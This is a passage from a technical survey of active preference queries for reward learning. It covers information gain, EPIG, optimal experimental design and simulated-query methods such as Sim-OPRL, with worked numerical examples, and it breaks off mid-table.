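IDRL ignores any reward that does not affect the choice of policy in its training environment, which is a problem if the reward model will later guide a policy in a different environment. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who is designing a flight-booking assistant. She penalizes price and stopovers, and the assistant picks the right flight from the training list. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Given a new list, it books a cheap overnight flight that she dislikes.

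Their method asks designers like Alice to choose between reward functions instead of behaviours, and it selects queries by information gain about the true reward. They chose all the queries in one environment and measured regret in many others. Actively selected queries led to substantially lower regret than random ones. Learning about the reward can therefore be worthwhile even when it makes no difference in the current environment. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best choice when a reward model has to generalize.

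Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify where the reward has to be right. The designer supplies an *alignment metric* $f(R_w, R_{w'})$, which measures how closely two reward functions agree in the ways that matter. The program then picks the query after which the remaining plausible reward functions should agree most:

$$\text{score}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid y}\left[f(R_w,R_{w'})\right].$$

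The inner average is over pairs of reward functions drawn from the belief as it would stand after answer $y$. Drawing new samples for every answer to every query would be slow. Ellis and colleagues show that one set of samples from the current belief is enough if the program weights each pair by the probability that both reward functions would give that answer:

$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_{y}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\left[P(y\mid q,w)\,P(y\mid q,w')\,f(R_w,R_{w'})\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\left[P(y\mid q,w'')\right]}.$$

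Two of the metrics compare a pair of reward functions on a set of deployment behaviours, which are examples from the environment where the reward will be used. The first measures how well each function predicts the preferences between these behaviours that the other implies. The second checks whether the two functions rank the behaviours similarly and by similar margins. A third metric, EPIC distance, compares the reward functions themselves while ignoring certain differences that cannot change the best policy.

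In the three-weight example, suppose the deployment set contains only runs of the two candidate policies. Whether two reward functions agree then depends only on $w_2 - w_3$. Asking about feature 1 would not change the score, so the program would compare features 2 and 3. If the deployment set also included runs that collect different amounts of feature 1, the weight on feature 1 would matter again. The designer can therefore protect against Alice's mistake by including some overnight flights in the set.

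Ellis and colleagues tested three cases in which the queries and the deployment behaviours came from different settings. The first used artificial trajectories with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in deployment. In the second, a robot arm fed a patient, and the queries were about a different model of arm from the one used in deployment. In the third, preferences about what counts as good writing were learned from Reddit comments on a veterinary forum and applied to a philosophy forum. Their method beat information gain about the parameters in all three cases, by up to 85%.

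These results show that targeting deployment behaviour makes the reward model more accurate on that behaviour, but Ellis and colleagues did not train policies on the learned rewards. They measured success with the same alignment metrics that the method optimizes, which favours the method. They also simulated every answer, including those about the Reddit comments, for which they generated 50 random sets of preferences. The method still has to be adapted to large neural networks, where sampling many plausible reward functions is difficult.

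### Information about future answers

A closely related score comes from ordinary supervised learning. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG), which measures how much one label should reveal about the labels of other examples. For preferences, an example is a pair of behaviours and its label is the annotator's answer. If $p_*$ is the target distribution of comparisons, the score is

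$$\text{EPIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q_*\sim p_*}\left[I(y;\, y_* \mid q, q_*)\right],$$

where $y_*$ is the answer that the annotator would give to the target comparison $q_*$. The idea goes back to David MacKay's work in 1992, according to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on the same score.

A program can estimate EPIG with an ensemble. Take a candidate query for which three equally likely reward models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its answer carries 0.245 nats about which model is right, but its value for a target comparison depends on how the models' predictions line up:

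| Predictions for the target comparison | Nats about its answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.094 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |

The middle row shows how this differs from disagreement. The models disagree about both the candidate query and the target comparison, but the answer to one gives no information about the other, because the candidate mainly separates the first model from the third, and those two make the same prediction for the target.

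Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that unlimited information about a model's parameters can be useless for prediction. Suppose a program needs to predict a smooth function between 0 and 1 but measures it at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. When $M$ is large, the points are so far apart that the measurements are almost independent, and each adds about $\tfrac12\ln 2 = 0.35$ nats of information about the parameters. As $M$ increases, the total grows without limit, but the information about the function between 0 and 1 shrinks towards zero.

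Larger pools make the problem worse, since they usually contain more obscure examples. In one experiment, choosing examples by parameter information gave lower accuracy as the pool grew. A replay buffer full of abandoned behaviour poses a similar risk. EPIG often outperformed parameter information across a range of datasets and models, and its advantage was largest when much of the pool was irrelevant to the target.

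A simpler remedy is to remove unusual examples from the pool first, much as Query-Policy Alignment restricts queries to recent runs. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that such filters can discard useful examples, because an example that is rare in the target distribution may share important features with common ones. An old clip of a robot avoiding an obstacle could show how people would judge a future policy in the same situation. EPIG can select that clip even if the current policy would never repeat the behavior. Calculating the EPIG score requires examples of target comparisons, but they don't have to be labeled.

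EPIG still takes little account of how much return would be lost by choosing the wrong policy. Once the reward is known, the answer is almost as predictable when two policies differ in return by 5 as when they differ by 50. Learning either answer therefore provides about the same number of nats, although a mistake about the second pair would lose ten times as much return. IDRL handles this better because it looks for the pair of policies with the most uncertain difference in return.

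*When, Where, How* (2026) applies expected predictive information gain (EPIG) to tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict missing labels without further training. To score a candidate example, one can add it to the table with each possible label in turn and measure how the model's predictions for the target examples change. A reward model that worked this way could score queries without retraining or an ensemble.

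*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG does not consider how a query helps learn a model's *hyperparameters*, the settings that control, for example, how quickly the modeled function tends to change across its inputs. If a reward model assumes that distant states are more alike than they are, it will overestimate how much an old comparison reveals about a new policy. Some queries outside the target distribution may therefore help check the model's assumptions.

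The designer must also decide where the target comparisons come from. When nothing better is available, Bickford Smith and colleagues sample them from the pool itself. For a preference learner with a large replay buffer, sampling from the pool would mostly target past behaviour, and sampling from the latest runs would target the current policy. To target the policy that training will produce, the designer needs examples of behaviour that has not happened yet, such as simulated runs of IDRL's candidate policies.

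## Optimal experimental design for future states

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with planning measurements. Given a forecast of the policy that training will produce, it shows how to divide a limited number of queries among the available pairs, and how much a wrong forecast would worsen the results. It can't provide the forecast itself.

### How much one comparison reveals

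Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, with the unknown weights now written as $\theta$. Add up each feature over the two segments of a query, and let $x$ be the first segment's totals minus the second's. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P = \sigma(x\cdot\theta), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function instead of a segment. Two queries with the same $x$ are equally informative, whatever the clips look like.

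Each answer pulls on the fitted weights in proportion to $(P-\mu)x$, where $\mu$ is 1 or 0 depending on which segment won. At the true weights, this pull averages zero, and its covariance is $P(1-P)\,xx^{\top}$. Since $P(1-P)$ is also the derivative $\sigma'(x\cdot\theta)$, adding up all the queries gives

$$M(\theta)=\sum_i \sigma'(x_i\cdot\theta)\,x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

This matrix is the *Fisher information*. With many answers, the covariance of the fitted weights is about $M^{-1}$, so the estimate of any combination $c\cdot\theta$ has a variance of about $c^{\top}M^{-1}c$. The matrix depends on the queries and the true weights but not on the answers, so a designer can plan the queries before collecting answers.

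A query is informative if its outcome is uncertain and its segments have very different features. The factor $\sigma'$ is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 for a reward difference of 1 and 0.045 for a difference of 3. The factor $xx^{\top}$ grows with the square of the feature difference. Suppose a robot's reward has two features, speed and smoothness, each with a true weight of 1:

| Feature difference $x$ | Reward difference | $\sigma'$ | Information about either weight if the other were known |
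| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, −3): fast and jerky against slow and smooth | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| (3, 3): better on both features | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.022 |
| (0.1, −0.1): nearly identical | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

The near-tie between very different segments is about 100 times as informative as the one-sided comparison and 900 times as informative as the comparison of near-copies. It makes the annotator trade speed against smoothness, which is what the reward model needs to learn. Entropy sampling would rank the top and bottom rows equally, because both have $P = 0.5$. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about language models. If the two best responses to a prompt have similar features, comparing them teaches the reward model very little.

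A query provides information only in the direction of its own $x$, so a set of near-ties can still leave some directions poorly measured. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* tests this with 100 artificial pairs and 15 features. Forty of the pairs were near-ties with small feature differences that mostly pointed in the same direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40 and learned little about the other directions, so it did significantly worse than every other method.

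Exact ties also provide no information about the overall size of the weights. The best comparisons for learning the size have a reward difference of about 2.4, where the annotator picks the better segment 92% of the time. Doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but not in language models, where the size of the rewards determines how much they count against the KL penalty.

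### Five ways to judge a set of queries

A set of queries produces a whole matrix $M$, so a designer needs a rule for deciding which of two matrices is better. Statisticians name the common rules by letter:

| Criterion | What it makes as small as possible | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D-optimality | The volume of the region of plausible weights | $\max\ \log\det M$ |
| A-optimality | The average variance of the individual weights | $\min\ \operatorname{tr}(M^{-1})$ |
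| G-optimality | The largest prediction variance in a set $\mathcal{X}$ | $\min\ \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}} x^{\top}M^{-1}x$ |
| V-optimality | The average prediction variance under a target distribution $p_*$ | $\min\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_*}[x^{\top}M^{-1}x]$ |
| c-optimality | The variance of one chosen combination $c\cdot\theta$ | $\min\ c^{\top}M^{-1}c$ |

D- and A-optimality have no term for a forecast of the policy. D-optimality doesn't depend on units, but A-optimality may choose different queries if the designer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second. The designer can include a forecast in G-optimality through the set $\mathcal{X}$, in V-optimality through the distribution $p_*$, and in c-optimality through the combination $c$.

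### Dividing 100 queries among three groups of states

Suppose a robot's states fall into three groups, and each query measures the reward of one group with independent noise of the same size. After $n_i$ queries about group $i$, the squared error of its estimated reward is proportional to $1/n_i$. If a policy visits the groups in proportion to $w_i$, its weighted error is

$$E=\sum_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}.$$

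This is V-optimality in its simplest form. Moving a query from one group to another stops helping when $w_i/n_i^2$ is the same for all groups, so the best $n_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{w_i}$.

The current policy visits the groups in the ratio 36:9:1. The square roots are 6, 3 and 1, so the best division of 100 queries is 60, 30 and 10. Training will reverse the ratio to 1:9:36, for which the best division is 10, 30 and 60. The table gives each division's error as a multiple of the lowest possible error for that policy.

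| Queries per group | Error on the current policy | Error on the future policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Equal | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Queries designed for the current policy leave 3.9 times the error of queries designed for the future policy. Nearly all of that error comes from the third group, which has most of the future visits but only ten queries. Matching the future design's error would take about 390 queries in the same 60/30/10 proportions, but only about 140 in equal proportions.

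If the designer follows the forecast and asks 10, 30 and 60 queries, but the policy doesn't change, the error is again 3.9 times the minimum. Following the forecast fully therefore beats dividing the queries equally only if the designer is at least 87% sure the forecast is right.

Hedging does better than either. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 90% chance that the forecast is right and a 10% chance that the policy will stay the same. Averaging the two sets of visits, weighted by those probabilities, gives about 20, 28 and 53 queries. The error is 6% above the minimum if the forecast is right, and 2.2 times the minimum if it is wrong.

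D-, A- and G-optimality all divide the queries equally here, if G-optimality minimizes the maximum prediction variance over the three groups. An equal split avoids the worst outcome but can't benefit from a good forecast.

c-optimality gives another answer. If the designer only needs to know which of the two policies is better, the combination that matters is the difference in their visits, which is in the ratio 35:0:−35. The best division is 50, 0 and 50. The middle group gets no queries because both policies visit it equally often, so an error there cancels, as in the regret bound. The 10/30/60 design would leave nearly three times as much variance in the estimated difference between the policies.

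### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

D- and G-optimality agree in this example because of a theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960. It applies to linear measurements with constant noise. Let $\lambda_x$ be the share of queries that use feature difference $x$, and let $V(\lambda)=\sum_x\lambda_x xx^{\top}$. If the available queries $\mathcal{X}$ span all $d$ feature dimensions, these statements are equivalent:

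- $\lambda$ maximizes $\log\det V(\lambda)$.
- $\lambda$ minimizes $\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}x^{\top}V(\lambda)^{-1}x$.
- That maximum equals $d$.

The last statement follows from the average of $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$ weighted by the design's shares. This average is $\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1}V)=d$, so the maximum can't be lower than $d$. The value $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$ is also the rate at which $\log\det V$ grows as $x$'s share increases, and shifting queries towards any $x$ with a value above $d$ raises the determinant. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds the optimal design by repeating such shifts.

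With $n$ queries chosen by an optimal design and a noise variance of 1, the largest prediction variance in the pool is $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features, however many pairs the pool contains. An optimal design needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ distinct queries, so with ten features, 55 pairs are enough even if the pool holds a million.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to queries in which people rank several responses at once. It also shows why drawing queries at random can fail. If only one of 2,000 prompts has a response with a certain feature, 300 random queries have an 86% chance of missing that prompt, while an optimal design would include it.

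The theorem's guarantee applies only to the comparisons in the pool, so an optimal design can't make up for a pool with poor coverage of the future policy.

### Asking about one set to learn about another

*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) separates the options a learner can measure from the options it must choose between, a setting it calls *transductive*. For example, a bartender can pour a customer several affordable whiskies to work out which expensive one to recommend. In drug discovery, a laboratory can test doses that would be unsafe for patients, because those doses may reveal more about which safe dose works best.

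Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible measurements and $\mathcal{Z}$ the set of items to choose from. Picking the best item requires only the differences between items, so the *XY-optimal* design is

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z,z'\in\mathcal{Z}}\ (z-z')^{\top}V(\lambda)^{-1}(z-z').$$

Preference-based reinforcement learning has the same structure. With a linear reward, a policy's expected return is

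$$J(\pi)=\theta\cdot\phi(\pi), \qquad \phi(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ is the policy's *feature expectations*, the average total of each feature that it collects. The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the feature differences of the pairs in the query pool, and $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the feature expectations of the candidate policies. The contrasts to learn are therefore $\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')$ for pairs of candidates.

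These contrasts are also the ones in the regret bound, which for a linear reward becomes

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\left(\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi)\right)\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

If the candidates include both the best policy $\pi^*$ and the optimized policy $\hat\pi$, a design that accurately estimates every contrast between candidates also keeps regret low. Lindner and colleagues note that transductive bandits are connected to IDRL, which chooses queries one at a time instead of planning a whole set.

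The best query may be very different from the policies it helps to compare. In a standard test problem that Fiez and colleagues use, the two leading items are almost identical, and the most useful measurement is of a third item whose value is zero. Suppose two candidate walking policies differ only in that one lifts its feet slightly higher. Comparing their runs reveals little because the feature difference $x$ is tiny. Two old clips, one with very high steps and one with shuffling, might have a feature difference 100 times as large. If the clips are otherwise equal and people still find them nearly tied, each answer is 10,000 times as informative.

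Like EPIG, a transductive design can therefore select old clips that Query-Policy Alignment would discard, but the pool must contain suitable clips. If the two clips in every available pair have the same step height, $V$ has no inverse and no choice of queries can reveal the weight on that feature.

Some contrasts need less precision than others. If one policy is far better than another, a rough estimate is enough to rule out the worse one. Fiez and colleagues proved that the number of measurements needed to identify the best item $z_*$ with error probability $\delta$ is at least

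$$\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\min_{\lambda}\max_{z\neq z_*}\frac{(z_*-z)^{\top}V(\lambda)^{-1}(z_*-z)}{\left((z_*-z)\cdot\theta\right)^2}.$$

A designer can't compute the ideal division of measurements because it depends on $\theta$. A plan fixed in advance can provably need up to about $d$ times as many measurements. In the test problem, a fixed plan spreads its measurements over all $d$ features, although only one feature separates the two leading items.

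Their algorithm, RAGE, gets close to the lower bound by working in rounds:

1. Compute the XY-optimal design for the items that remain.
2. Take enough measurements to estimate every difference to the precision set for this round.
3. Remove any item that another item clearly beats.
4. Halve the margin and repeat until one item is left.

In a simulated transductive problem where each measurement was a noisy number, RAGE needed far fewer measurements than a fixed XY-optimal design. If the measurements were preference comparisons, the designer would also have to account for the factor $\sigma'$ and recompute the candidate policies' feature expectations as training continues.

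### What preference-learning methods make accurate

Two further methods use experimental design for sequential tasks. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REGIME, and Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced LRPO-OD. Together with the three papers on language-model responses, they cover quite different targets:

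| Method | Source of the queries | What the design tries to get right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | A given set of prompts and responses | Predictions for the worst-predicted prompt in the set |
| Scheid and colleagues | Responses from the initial model | The choice of the best available response, on the worst prompt |
| *Towards Optimality* | A given set of response pairs | Which response is better in every pair |
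| Zhan and colleagues | Runs of any two policies in a class | The returns of all policies in the class |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Runs of policies trained on plausible rewards | All the reward weights |

The three language-model methods design for responses that already exist. None of them forecasts what the trained model will write.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their method, Dope, on 2,000 questions from each of two datasets. On one dataset it needed 150 queries to rank responses as well as the best alternative did with 500, and on the other it needed 300 instead of 1,000. However, a fitted choice model simulated all the answers. They also measured ranking errors on the same questions that the design covered. They leave a version for average error to future work. It could give more weight to the prompts and responses that matter most to the trained policy.

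Scheid and colleagues proved that the regret of their design shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt{T}$ for $d$ features and $T$ comparisons, and that no method can do better in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The constants are so large that, with 100 features, the upper bound on expected regret falls below 2, the largest regret possible in their setting, only after more than 30 million comparisons. The theorem therefore describes how regret falls as labels accumulate, but a designer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

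They also proved that no method can guarantee low regret if the available responses change arbitrarily during data collection. For example, suppose every prompt but the last offers responses that differ only in feature 1, and the responses to the last prompt differ only in feature 2. One noisy comparison can't reliably reveal the sign of the weight on feature 2. A changing policy could cause the same problem if its behaviour started to differ in ways that no earlier query had tested.

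*Towards Optimality* replaces G-optimality with a criterion that divides each pair's uncertainty by its reward difference:

$$\min_{\lambda}\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\frac{\sqrt{x^{\top}M(\lambda,\theta)^{-1}x}}{|x\cdot\theta|},$$

where $M(\lambda,\theta)$ is the Fisher information with queries in the proportions $\lambda$. A simpler greedy version asks about the pair with the largest value of the confidence interval's half-width minus the estimated reward difference. It therefore skips a pair with a wide interval if the whole interval is on one side of zero.

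The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal method. Suppose there are $d$ separate pairs, one for each feature, and the reward difference is $\varepsilon$ for one pair and 1 for the rest. A G-optimal method needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 15 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 1,500 labels against 115, ignoring constants and logarithms.

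A policy can be good even if the reward model gets some pairs wrong. In this example, most of the greedy rule's labels go to the pair with a difference of 0.1, where choosing the worse option would lose only 0.1 of reward. A designer who cared only about regret might stop collecting labels much earlier. The paper defends its target of getting every pair right on the grounds that a reward model can identify the best of three responses and still misjudge the other two. That error matters when a KL penalty keeps some probability on all three, but less when the policy always picks the best.

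The paper did test one step towards a policy. Reward models trained on the selected labels each picked the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives on average at three label budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero and its lead over D-optimal design was fairly small. The paper leaves open how the reward model's performance affects the final language model.

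REGIME comes closer to the question of future policies, because it compares policies by their feature expectations. It works as follows:

1. Explore without rewards or labels to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions.
2. Use this model to find the two policies whose feature expectations differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, as measured by $(\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'))^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'))$. Add this pair to the coverage matrix $\Sigma$ and repeat.
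3. Run all the chosen pairs and have people compare the results.
4. Fit the reward and train the final policy.

People can answer all the queries in one session, and the same runs can be reused to learn several rewards. But REGIME covers every policy in the class, including terrible ones, so it uses labels on comparisons that won't affect the final choice.

Zhan and colleagues proved that about $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, regardless of the number of states and leaving out factors such as the length of a run. The factor $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest possible value of $\sigma'$, and it grows exponentially with the maximum reward of a run. It is about 150 when that maximum is 5 and about 22,000 when it is 10. When one run is far better than the other, the label is almost certain in advance and gives little information.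 They therefore also propose comparing single actions, which usually differ much less in value than whole runs do.

Step 2 is also hard to compute because REGIME maximizes the length of a difference between two policies, rather than a weighted sum of the features a policy collects, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call this kind of problem intractable even when the states and actions fit in a small table.

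LRPO-OD avoids that search by generating policies with Thompson sampling, as IDRL does. It pairs a run of each sampled policy with a run of the policy trained on the current weight estimate, and collects pairs until labelling them would increase the determinant of the information matrix by a set factor. A greedy D-optimal procedure then selects pairs from the batch, possibly repeating some, until they provide as much information as labelling every pair once would.

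The acquisition function in LRPO-OD is designed to reduce uncertainty about all the weights, even those that don't affect the choice of policy. The labels focus on future behaviour because the query pool contains runs of policies that could still turn out to be best. If all of these policies collect the same amount of some feature on average, their runs will differ in it only by chance, and D-optimality will usually have few queries to choose from that are informative about its weight.

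On Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compared LRPO-OD with a version that labelled every pair and with one that also updated after every round. All three came close to a policy trained on the true reward, and LRPO-OD reached the highest performance with significantly fewer queries. However, the answers were synthetic and the task is easy. The method also has to train a policy in every round, which would take a lot of computation on harder tasks.

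The theory for LRPO-OD bounds the total regret of the policies it tries during learning. For the final policy, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues analyse a different variant that labels every pair, and show that about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough. With ten features and $\kappa=150$, this is 15 times fewer than REGIME's $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$, again ignoring constants. Whether one algorithm can achieve both guarantees is an open question.

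### Designing without knowing the weights

The true weights affect the best design because they determine how informative each answer is, through $\sigma'$, and which policies are close enough to the best to be worth comparing.

The simplest way to handle $\sigma'$ is to treat it as constant. Mukherjee and colleagues replace it with a lower bound, so they can compute the whole design before anyone answers a query. They also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit for two-way comparisons. Their assumptions may help explain this, because if the features and weights all have length at most 1, reward differences can't exceed 2 and $\sigma'$ varies by a factor of at most 2.4.

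Long segments can have much larger reward differences. At a difference of 10, $\sigma'$ is about 5,500 times smaller than at a tie. A design that ignores this would score the comparison between the fast, jerky clip and the slow, smooth one as no more informative than a comparison where one clip is better on both features, although the first is 100 times as informative. It may even rank one-sided comparisons higher, since these often have the largest feature differences.

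Designers can instead use the current estimate of $\theta$ and update the design after each batch of answers. *Towards Optimality* starts with a G-optimal batch to get an initial estimate. But standard confidence intervals assume that earlier answers did not influence the choice of queries. To keep its guarantee, the paper's full algorithm repeats all of its main queries at the end and fits the final reward model only to the new answers. The greedy version skips this step and has no such guarantee.

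LRPO-OD adapts the choice of policies but keeps $\sigma'$ constant in its information matrix, because updating the matrix then takes much less computation. This could be a reasonable compromise while the policies being compared have similar returns. It is riskier early in training, when one run may be far better than the other.

### When the features are wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the features are known and fixed. In a language model, $\phi$ is usually the output of one of the last layers. Liu and colleagues list its dimension as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one. With 4,096 features, the Kiefer-Wolfowitz limit on the number of distinct queries is about 8.4 million, so it no longer guarantees a small set.

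Researchers therefore simplify the problem. Mukherjee and colleagues compressed the text representations of questions and answers from 768 dimensions to as few as six before combining them. *Towards Optimality* trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model. Developers normally train the whole reward model, which changes the features as answers to the queries arrive. Queries that were optimal for the old features may be poor choices for the new ones.

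Missing features are a more serious problem. If the features record a robot's speed but not its posture, running and sliding along the ground at the same speed have the same $\phi$. The formulas then give zero variance for the difference between them, so no criterion in the table would select that comparison, even if the future policy slides.

Design formulas can also favour queries that are too extreme. Suppose people value speed up to 2 metres per second but not beyond that, while the reward model assumes that value rises steadily with speed. The candidate policies run at 1 and 1.5 metres per second. Comparing a stationary robot with one moving at 10 metres per second looks about 180 times as informative as comparing the candidates directly, because the feature difference is 20 times as large. But the true reward difference is only 2, so the model would learn that each extra metre per second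 is worth 0.2 instead of 1. It would undervalue the faster candidate, and more answers to the same query would only narrow the estimate around the wrong value. Comparing the candidates directly would take many more answers but would give the correct value.

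## Generating queries from predicted policies

Optimal design takes its forecast and query pool as given. Other methods produce both by predicting what the policy might do after more training and generating examples of that behaviour. People judge these examples before the policy adopts the behaviour.

When a policy controls a robot or treats a hospital patient, generating queries from it requires a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A language model doesn't need a simulator because it can write the response itself.

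### Simulated runs of candidate policies

Pace and colleagues developed Sim-OPRL for learning from old records when experiments are too dangerous. It trains a world model on the records, then repeats these steps:

1. Train five reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers so far.
2. For each reward model, train a candidate policy inside the world model. IDRL builds its candidates in a similar way.
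3. Simulate ten runs of each candidate.
4. Find the two runs, from different candidates, on which the reward models' predicted answers are furthest apart. Ask the annotator to compare them.

The candidate for reward model $\hat r_i$ maximizes $\hat r_i(s,a)-\lambda_T u_T(s,a)$. The penalty $u_T$ is large where five versions of the world model give very different predictions of the next state. Sim-OPRL is optimistic about rewards, because behaviour that scores well under only one reward model can still become a query, but pessimistic about dynamics, because candidates avoid actions with unpredictable results. This difference makes sense because an annotator's answer can correct a mistaken reward but not the world model.

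The final policy is pessimistic about both. On a small test task, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the pessimism from the final policy or from the simulated runs, and when they compared any two candidates instead of the most uncertain pair.

### How the coverage term disappears

The main alternative is OPRL, a 2022 method that compares stored runs, choosing them at random or by disagreement. For $N$ answers, the reward-error terms in the two regret bounds are

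$$\text{OPRL: } 2\alpha\kappa\, C_R\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(m/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad \text{Sim-OPRL: } 2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(m/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $m$ measures the number of distinguishable reward functions, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, $c$ is a constant, $\kappa$ is the same factor as in REGIME's bound, and $\alpha$ is at most 1. The coverage coefficient $C_R$ is the uncertainty about comparisons involving the best policy's runs, divided by the uncertainty about stored pairs. If $C_R$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 1, OPRL needs 100 times as many answers for the same bound.

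Sim-OPRL has no such coefficient because its queries come from the candidates. If the true reward is among the plausible ones, one candidate is the best policy for that reward in the pessimistic world model. Sim-OPRL selects the most uncertain pair of candidates for each query, so comparisons involving that policy can't be more uncertain on average than the ones people answer. The bound's other term, for errors in the world model, still contains a coverage coefficient, so the records must show how the environment responds to the best policy's actions.

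But the theorem can't be true for every class of reward functions. Suppose one of a million actions earns 1 and the rest earn 0, so there are a million possible reward functions. The bound grows only with the logarithm of that number, but the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of actions. Even 10,000 comparisons can include at most 2% of the actions, so the program will probably miss the good one.

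The proof shows that each plausible reward function has a small average error on the queries. It doesn't follow that the largest disagreement per query is also small on average, as the proof claims, because different functions can be wrong about different queries. The result is therefore missing a factor, which should be modest when rewards depend on a few shared features, since each answer then gives information about many behaviours. The argument for generating queries still holds, because it depends on which behaviour people see and not on the exact rate.

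### Queries needed with stored, simulated and real runs

The table shows how many answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best return, on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures are averages over six experiments with 95% confidence intervals, and all answers came from the true reward. PbOP, originally a theoretical algorithm, runs its candidates in the real environment and improves its dynamics model as it goes.

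| Task | OPRL, random | OPRL, disagreement | Sim-OPRL | PbOP, real interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star MDP | 32 ± 4 | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
| Gridworld | 105 ± 11 | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 |
| Four-room maze | 92 ± 7 | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 ± 9 | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 |
| Sepsis simulation | Not reached | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 |

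Star MDP is a five-state task that favours simulation. Every stored run passes through a state with a negative reward, so both sides of every comparison include it and people's answers reveal little about it. Sim-OPRL can simulate a run that avoids the state and compare it with one that visits it.

The sepsis task has 1,440 patient states and combinations of three treatments. The only rewards are 1 for survival and −1 for death. Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many answers as OPRL with disagreement, and PbOP needed a third as many again. These numbers are approximate because the program collected answers in batches of 100. The figure of 75 is less than one batch, so it presumably comes from interpolation.

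OPRL might also do better with more computation, since its disagreement version chose each query from only 45 candidate pairs. Sim-OPRL's advantage was smaller when Pace and colleagues fixed the number of answers instead. After 30 answers on the random HalfCheetah data, Sim-OPRL scored 49 ± 9 and OPRL with disagreement scored 47 ± 10. With data that included expert runs, the scores were 80 ± 6 and 72 ± 6.

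The quality of the world model also affects the number of answers needed. If the target is a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ and the world model alone causes a loss of $\varepsilon_T$, the theory requires answers in proportion to $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$. With a target of 20 points, a world model that causes a loss of 15 points requires nine times as many answers as one that causes a loss of 5. In the Star MDP experiments, smaller sets of records did increase the number of answers needed.

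### Hypothetical behaviour, including behaviour to avoid

Sim-OPRL shows only what some candidate policy would do. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, went further and had a program construct behaviour to order. Their method, ReQueST, searches for the run $\tau$ that maximizes

$$A(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $A$ is an acquisition function and $p(\tau)$ is the run's probability under a world model. A larger $\lambda$ makes the run more realistic. The program adjusts the states and actions step by step in the direction that raises the total, and repeats the search for four acquisition functions:

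| What the search maximizes | Purpose | Result in a car-racing game |
| --- | --- | --- |
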